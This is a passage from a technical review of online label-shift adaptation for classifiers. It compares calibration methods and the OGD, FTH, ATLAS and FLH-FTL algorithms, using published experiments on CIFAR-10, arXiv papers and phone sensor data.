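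The difference matters once there are three classes. Suppose that flu, hay fever and colds were equally common in training, and that a group of patients all receive the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but 60% actually have flu, 10% have hay fever and 30% have a cold. The confidence in flu is correct, so the ECE for this group is zero. If flu then falls to 10% of all patients and the other two rise to 45% each, hay fever gets the highest reweighted score, even though a cold is three times as likely as hay fever in this group.

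Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it cannot raise the scores of one class and lower those of another. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that it often left systematic errors, with average scores that did not match the class frequencies even without shift. They proposed bias-corrected temperature scaling, which replaces z_i/T with z_i/T + b_i, where b_i is a separate constant for each class. They then estimated the new label frequencies with expectation-maximisation, the offline method of Saerens and colleagues. The results below are medians for CIFAR-10 under their most severe random shifts, with 8,000 held-out and 8,000 shifted images. They measured ECE on unshifted data.

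| Calibration | ECE | Squared error of the estimated ratios q_t/q_0 | Accuracy gain from adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70% | 0.00795 | 5.32 points |
| Temperature scaling | 1.00% | 0.00693 | 5.49 points |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.92% | 0.00022 | 5.75 points |

The two calibration methods had almost the same ECE, but adding bias terms cut the estimation error by a factor of about 30. The effect on accuracy was much smaller and varied between data sets. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling alone raised the accuracy gain from 14 points to about 25, and bias terms gave no further gain at the largest sample size. On retina scans for diabetic eye disease, where the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%, the gain was 1.6 points without calibration, 2.1 with temperature scaling and 3.7 with bias terms.

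Expectation-maximisation divides by the old class frequencies, which Alexandari and colleagues normally took from the model's average scores. On the retina data, accuracy after temperature scaling fell by about 92 points when they used the true label frequencies instead. The choice made no difference when the calibration included bias terms. Expectation-maximisation feeds its corrected scores back into the next estimate, so a systematic error can grow from round to round. Wu and colleagues also divide by true label frequencies, but they avoid this feedback by estimating q_t from the unadapted classifier's predictions.

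In a footnote, Alexandari and colleagues warn that using confusion-matrix estimates to reweight uncalibrated scores can sometimes lower accuracy. The 2021 paper's method would do the same thing without its temperature scaling step.

Garg and colleagues proved that expectation-maximisation's estimates converge to the true label frequencies if the full score list is calibrated and the confusion matrix built from the scores has an inverse. They also gave a two-class example in which the estimate is wrong whenever calibration fails, however much data arrives. The same happens with the crude classifier. If 20% of patients have flu, it gives the higher of its two flu scores to 38% of all patients. With calibrated scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the method correctly infers a flu share of 20%. With overconfident scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it infers 35%, while the confusion-matrix estimate is 20% in both cases.

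The general error bound of Garg and colleagues has one part that shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows and another that is proportional to the calibration error. The confusion matrix avoids the second part, but it amounts to a coarse form of calibration. Every patient with the same predicted class gets the same probabilities, which loses the difference between a score of 0.55 and one of 0.95. In their experiments, maximum likelihood with bias-corrected scores had between a tenth and a half of the confusion matrix's squared error. When they gave it only the predicted classes, it did about as well as the confusion matrix, so the advantage came from the finer scores.

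*Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to data streams. Its method estimates the label frequencies with a separate calibrated classifier and uses the estimates to adapt the original one. The adapted classifier's estimation error again has a part that vanishes over time and a part that depends on calibration quality. Finer calibration preserves more information but is harder to fit from limited labelled data, so the paper's calibration method is designed to balance information against ease of fitting.

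### Confidence after adaptation

A classifier calibrated on the training data does not stay calibrated under label shift without correction. In a two-class simulation, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) changed the class frequencies from 50/50 to 20/80. Reweighting a calibrated classifier with estimated class frequencies restored nearly perfect calibration, and using the true frequencies gave almost the same result.

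Wu and colleagues measured only the error rate of their adapted classifiers, so they did not test whether confidence stays reliable under drift. Low error does not guarantee reliable confidence. Suppose that 60% of patients have flu and the crude classifier uses a flu weight of 0.69. Its diagnoses are as accurate as they would be with the correct weight of 0.60, but it gives an 84% chance of flu to patients whose actual chance is 78%.

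Averaging over time can also hide the problem. If flu makes up 20% of patients for half the year and 80% for the other half, the crude classifier without adaptation gives every patient with the higher score a 70% chance of flu. The actual chance is 37% in the first half and 90% in the second. Over the whole year, exactly 70% of these patients have flu, so a yearly calibration check would miss the error.

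Checking calibration normally requires labels, but *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) showed how to estimate it without labels from the new conditions. With the crude classifier, 35% of the training patients had flu and received the higher score. When flu falls from 50% to 20%, its frequency ratio is 0.4, so this group should shrink to 14% of patients. The clinic can see that 38% of its new patients receive the higher score, so 14/38, or 37%, of them have flu, compared with the 70% that the classifier states.

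LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimises this estimated error on the unlabelled data. In tests on images and text, it matched or beat the other calibration methods on average. However, Popordanoska and colleagues tested single shifts with a batch of new data, and changing the temperature can correct scores only to a limited extent. In a two-class problem, it can lower a score of 0.7 towards 0.5 but never below it, so it could not reach the correct 37%, although reweighting can.

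All of these corrections depend on the label shift assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that output a set of plausible classes and aim to include the true one at a chosen rate for every class. If the shift can take any form, unlabelled inputs are not enough to check that the sets still meet this target, so someone has to label a sample of the new data.

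## How well do the algorithms perform, in the paper and in later tests?

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on images with simulated drift and on research papers in order of submission. They favoured online gradient descent (OGD). In later comparisons by researchers proposing their own algorithms, OGD often ranked near the bottom.

### Simulated drift on CIFAR-10

For the simulation, Wu and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on three fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images, then drew 100,000 inputs, one at a time, from the test images. The drift used two sets of label frequencies. In one, 55% of the images showed dogs and each of the other nine classes made up 5%. In the other, cats made up 55% and every other class 5%.

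The frequencies stayed at the dog-heavy mix (constant drift), moved gradually from dogs to cats (monotone), switched back and forth at fixed intervals (periodic), or switched at increasingly long intervals (exponentially periodic). The table gives selected error rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. "Best fixed" is the best single reweighting vector in hindsight, and OGD uses the surrogate loss.

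| Method | Constant | Monotone | Switch every 100 | Switch every 1,000 | Switch every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 12.43 | 11.63 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| Best fixed | 7.78 | 10.24 | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| FTH | 7.68 | 10.36 | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 |
| Window of 100 | 8.71 | 10.19 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| Window of 1,000 | 7.74 | 9.52 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| OGD | 7.78 | 9.75 | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

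Under constant drift, where the label frequencies change only once, adapting removed more than a third of the errors. FTH's slight lead over the best fixed classifier is no larger than the standard deviation between runs, about 0.1 points. This is also the easiest case, because an offline method could handle a single change.

When the frequencies switched every 10,000 steps, the best fixed classifier lowered the error by 1.4 points and the window of 1,000 lowered it by 3.8. OGD met its guarantee by matching the best fixed classifier, but its error was still 2.2 points higher than the window's, probably because its updates are so small. It did better when the phases were very long. In one exponentially periodic test, where each phase was five times as long as the one before and one lasted 62,500 steps, OGD's error was 8.50%, compared with 10.25% for the best fixed classifier and 7.67% for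 the window of 1,000.

The windows of 1,000 and 100 steps each failed when the frequencies switched at intervals equal to the window's length. Just after a switch from dogs to cats, such a window contains only estimates from the dog phase. Halfway through the cat phase, it contains equal numbers from both phases, and it contains only cat-phase estimates just as the frequencies switch back to dogs. The weights therefore favour the wrong animal half the time. The window of 100 is also noisier, which raised its error to 12.15%, above the base classifier's 11.63%. A window twice as long as the phase would always contain equal numbers of estimates from both phases and would do about as well as FTH.

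In a simple average of the seven results, the window of 1,000 had a lower error (8.85%) than OGD (9.35%), although Wu and colleagues write that OGD had the best accuracy on average across these scenarios. The better argument for OGD is that it never did noticeably worse than the best fixed classifier, while every window length did so at least once. Someone who doesn't know how long the phases will last can't be sure of choosing a window length that avoids this.

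The standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty. The three runs differed only in the inputs drawn, and the CIFAR-10 test set has just 1,000 images of dogs, so each appeared about 55 times per run under constant drift. A different network or new photographs could change the error rates by more than 0.1 points, but would affect the comparison between algorithms less, since all were tested on the same images.

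### Research papers in order of submission

The second test used 233,748 computer science papers posted between 1991 and 2020 on arXiv, a public research archive. The classifier had to assign each paper to one of 23 subject categories using the words in its abstract. Wu and colleagues sorted the papers by date and trained a linear classifier on the earliest half. They used the next quarter to calibrate the classifier and estimate its confusion matrix, and tested on the last quarter of 58,437 papers.

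The base classifier's error was 27.21%, and the best fixed reweighting lowered it to 25.56%. FTH's error was 25.62%. OGD's was 25.52% with finite differences and 25.70% with the surrogate loss, the reverse of their order in the simulations. The windows did worse, with errors of 25.87% for 10,000 papers, 26.09% for 1,000 and 30.14% for 100. The 100-paper window did worse than not adapting at all, which is unsurprising because it contains only about four papers per category.

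FTH, OGD and the best fixed classifier clearly improve on the base classifier, but it is unclear whether the three differ from one another. Their error rates are all within 0.18 points of each other, which is about the standard error of a single error rate on 58,437 papers. A paired comparison would be more precise, because the methods classify the same papers and mostly make the same mistakes, but Wu and colleagues report only the averages. If OGD and FTH differed in correctness on 2% of papers, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06 points.

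The test therefore supports correcting for the change between the training papers and the later ones. It gives little evidence that adapting to the drift within the test period helped, because a single fixed correction did just as well.

The label shift assumption is also doubtful here, because research topics and vocabulary within a category change. A computer vision abstract from 2019 probably mentions different methods from one from 2009. The papers used for the confusion matrix are older than the test papers, so the matrix may have been out of date. This would bias the estimated frequencies, and averaging over more papers would not remove the bias.

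### Later comparisons

Wu and colleagues recommended OGD as a practical default because it performed well in both tests and is simple and easy to implement. Two later papers compared OGD with newer algorithms under harsher drift.

The table gives error rates in per cent. Its two columns for synthetic data come from a 2022 paper by Bai et al., who used three classes and 10,000 rounds of 100 inputs each. The class frequencies moved between equal shares and a single class making up all the inputs, a much larger change than between 55% dogs and 55% cats. The CIFAR-10 column comes from a 2023 paper by Baby et al., who used similar patterns of drift on several data sets, with 1,000 steps of ten inputs each. Under square-wave drift the class frequencies switch at regular intervals, and under Bernoulli drift they switch at random times.

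| Method | Synthetic, linear drift | Synthetic, square-wave drift | CIFAR-10, Bernoulli drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 7.87 | 7.87 | 16 |
| OGD | 6.08 | 7.11 | 16 |
| FTH | 4.70 | 6.50 | 11 |
| ATLAS | 5.44 | 4.27 | 13 |
| FLH-FTL | not tested | not tested | 10 |
| True frequencies | not tested | not tested | 5.4 |

Under square-wave drift, ATLAS, which combines several step sizes, had an error rate 2.8 points lower than OGD's. Bai and colleagues also tested gradient descent on the same loss as ATLAS but with only one step size, and its error was 6.17%. Changing the loss and updating the model's parameters therefore accounted for about 0.9 points of the difference, and combining step sizes accounted for the other 1.9.

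FTH's lead under linear drift is harder to explain. The frequencies changed very slowly, so a window of 100 rounds, or 10,000 inputs, should have tracked them almost perfectly. Yet its error was 5.27%, higher than that of FTH, which averages over the whole past. Poorly calibrated scores could explain this, because the true frequencies are then no longer the best weights. But ATLAS had a lower error than FTH on all six real data sets on which Bai et al. simulated linear drift.

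Neither OGD nor FTH was consistently better on those six data sets. Bai and colleagues tested each data set with four patterns of drift, and OGD had the lower error in 9 of the 24 comparisons, FTH in 14, with one tie. OGD did better in all four comparisons on arXiv papers, where its error under Bernoulli drift was 24.82% and FTH's was 27.69%. It did worse in all four on CIFAR-10, where the errors under the same pattern were 17.66% for OGD and 17.06% for FTH. ATLAS had a lower error than OGD in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but it also updates the linear layer with stored labelled data, which can improve the classifier itself as well as adapt it to the new frequencies.

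### Why OGD did badly in the 2023 tests

On CIFAR-10 with Bernoulli drift, OGD did no better than the base classifier, and its error was 4 percentage points higher than the best fixed classifier's 12%. Several differences from the 2021 set-up could explain this.

One possible reason for the gap is the shorter run. OGD's regret bound is proportional to 1/√T, so it is ten times looser at 1,000 steps than at 100,000. If the largest gradient length L is 1, the bound allows 4.5 percentage points of extra error over the best fixed classifier, which is enough to account for the gap. The drift was also fast compared with OGD's steps. OGD needs 32 steps to move all the weight from one class to another, even if every step is as long as possible and in the right direction. The frequencies switched with a probability of about 1 in 32 at each step, so on average they had switched again by the time OGD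 could have adapted.

Wu and colleagues also had more held-out data. They used 20,000 labelled images for calibration and the confusion matrix, whereas Baby and colleagues used 1,000 in their main tests, or about 100 per class. Baby and colleagues argue that the smaller set is more realistic, because developers prefer to train the final model on as much of their data as possible. When they repeated the tests with 10,000 held-out images, OGD's error under sinusoidal drift (a smooth, regular cycle) fell from 13% to 11%, the same as the best fixed classifier's. Under Bernoulli drift it was still 15%, compared with 12% for FTH, so having less held-out data explains only part of the result.

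The tuning also favoured the new algorithm. Baby and colleagues gave FLH-FTL a higher learning rate than its theory prescribes, because earlier work had found the theoretical rate too low. They kept the rates suggested in the original papers for OGD and ATLAS. Those rates may also be too low, and a higher one could have helped OGD follow such fast drift.

The windowed variant had a similar disadvantage. Baby and colleagues fixed the window at 100 steps, while the sinusoidal drift completed a cycle about every 32 steps, so the window covered about three cycles. The variant's reported errors were identical to FTH's on all six data sets with simulated drift. These tests provide little evidence of how well a shorter window could perform.

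FLH-FTL, which adjusts its averaging period automatically, was the best algorithm overall in these tests, but often by a small margin. Under Bernoulli drift its error was 0.1 to 1.1 points lower than FTH's, depending on the data set, and under sinusoidal drift the two were almost equal. On CIFAR-10 with Bernoulli drift, it gained only 6 of the 10.6 points that a learner with the true frequencies would have gained, and FTH gained 5.

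Baby and colleagues also compared reweighting, the method Wu and colleagues chose, with retraining the last layer, which takes more computation. Both methods used the same frequency estimates and all the held-out data. On CIFAR-10, their errors were the same to the nearest percentage point under all four patterns of drift. On synthetic data, reweighting's error was 0.4 to 0.9 points lower.

### Real sensor data

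Apart from the 2021 arXiv test, the main evidence on real drift comes from the Sussex-Huawei Locomotion (SHL) data set. It contains phone sensor readings, and the task is to recognise whether the person carrying the phone is still, walking, running, cycling, or travelling by car or bus. The label frequencies change as people go about their day.

Bai and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 labelled readings, then tested it on 77,000 others in chronological order. All the data came from 11 days. They found that ATLAS and its variant ATLAS-ADA, which uses past data to predict the next frequencies, had the lowest average error throughout. Baby and colleagues ran a similar test with 70,000 readings over 7,000 steps and little held-out data. They report results in line with their simulations, in which FLH-FTL usually did best. Both papers show the errors only as graphs, and each paper's results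 favour the algorithm it proposes.

These tests are more convincing than tests with simulated drift because they keep the data's real order, but the label shift assumption may fail here too. Successive readings from one bus journey resemble each other more than readings from different journeys, and people may carry their phones differently from day to day.

### Improving the network during use

All of these algorithms leave most of the network unchanged. In 2021, Wu and colleagues suggested that future work could update the base classifier itself, and three of them co-wrote a 2024 follow-up that does this. The follow-up, by Wu, Datta and colleagues, uses self-supervised learning, which trains a network on a task whose answers come from the data itself. In their main example, the method rotates unlabelled images and trains the network to predict the angle. This can improve the features that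 the network extracts from images.

The method collects inputs for 100 steps, updates the feature layers, then retrains and recalibrates the final layer on the original training data. Meanwhile, an existing algorithm such as FTH continues to adapt to the label frequencies. On CIFAR-10 with sinusoidal drift, again over 1,000 steps of ten inputs each, the feature updates lowered the error of every algorithm tested.

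| Algorithm | Error without feature updates | Error with feature updates |
|---|---|---|
| OGD | 13.65% | 10.8% |
| FTH | 12.04% | 8% |
| ATLAS | 12.18% | 10.1% |
| FLH-FTL | 12.02% | 7.45% |

Without feature updates, the errors of FTH, ATLAS and FLH-FTL were within 0.2 points of one another. The updates reduced their errors by 2 to 4.6 points, so in this test a better network mattered more than the choice among these three algorithms. OGD had the highest error both with and without the updates.

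More frequent updates did not help. When Wu, Datta and colleagues updated the features at every step, OGD's error rose slightly to 13.9%, and its running time increased from about 1 minute to 385 minutes. With only ten images per update, the training signal is noisy. Updating every 100 steps took about 5 minutes, while updating every 500 steps lost most of the benefit.

The method also needs the original training data to get the best results with reweighting algorithms. Without that data, FTH's error was 10.24%, still an improvement on 12.04%. Wu, Datta and colleagues also report gains on images with added noise, fog or pixelation, where ordinary label shift no longer holds.

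### A Bayesian estimator for many classes

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, with equal numbers of training images. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, the November 2025 paper that adapts expectation-maximisation to streaming data, reports experiments on two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). In the training sets, some classes are up to about 50 times as common as others.

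OGD and FTH depend on the confusion-matrix estimate, which can break down under these conditions. In one of the most unbalanced CIFAR-100 tests, correcting the classifier with this estimate gave 45.06% accuracy, while expectation-maximisation gave 52.93%. In the ImageNet test with the most unbalanced new frequencies, however, the confusion matrix did better than expectation-maximisation, with 50.93% accuracy against 46.02%. The new online algorithm reached 52.22% in that test, and an offline version of the Bayesian method, which can use the whole batch at once, reached 52.78%.

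The paper cites OGD and FTH but compares its algorithm only with offline methods, and the label frequencies stay fixed during each test, so these results do not show how the algorithm would compare with OGD or FTH under drift. Even with fixed frequencies, the online estimates took about 1,500 to 2,000 inputs to settle on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 or more on ImageNet. One setting makes the algorithm respond faster but makes its estimates less accurate, as choosing a shorter window does.

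Methods that receive true labels after each prediction would also be hard to compare directly. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels to train copies of a model from different starting times and to favour the copies that have recently been most accurate. This method does not need to assume label shift, but a clinic that never learns the true diagnoses could not use it.
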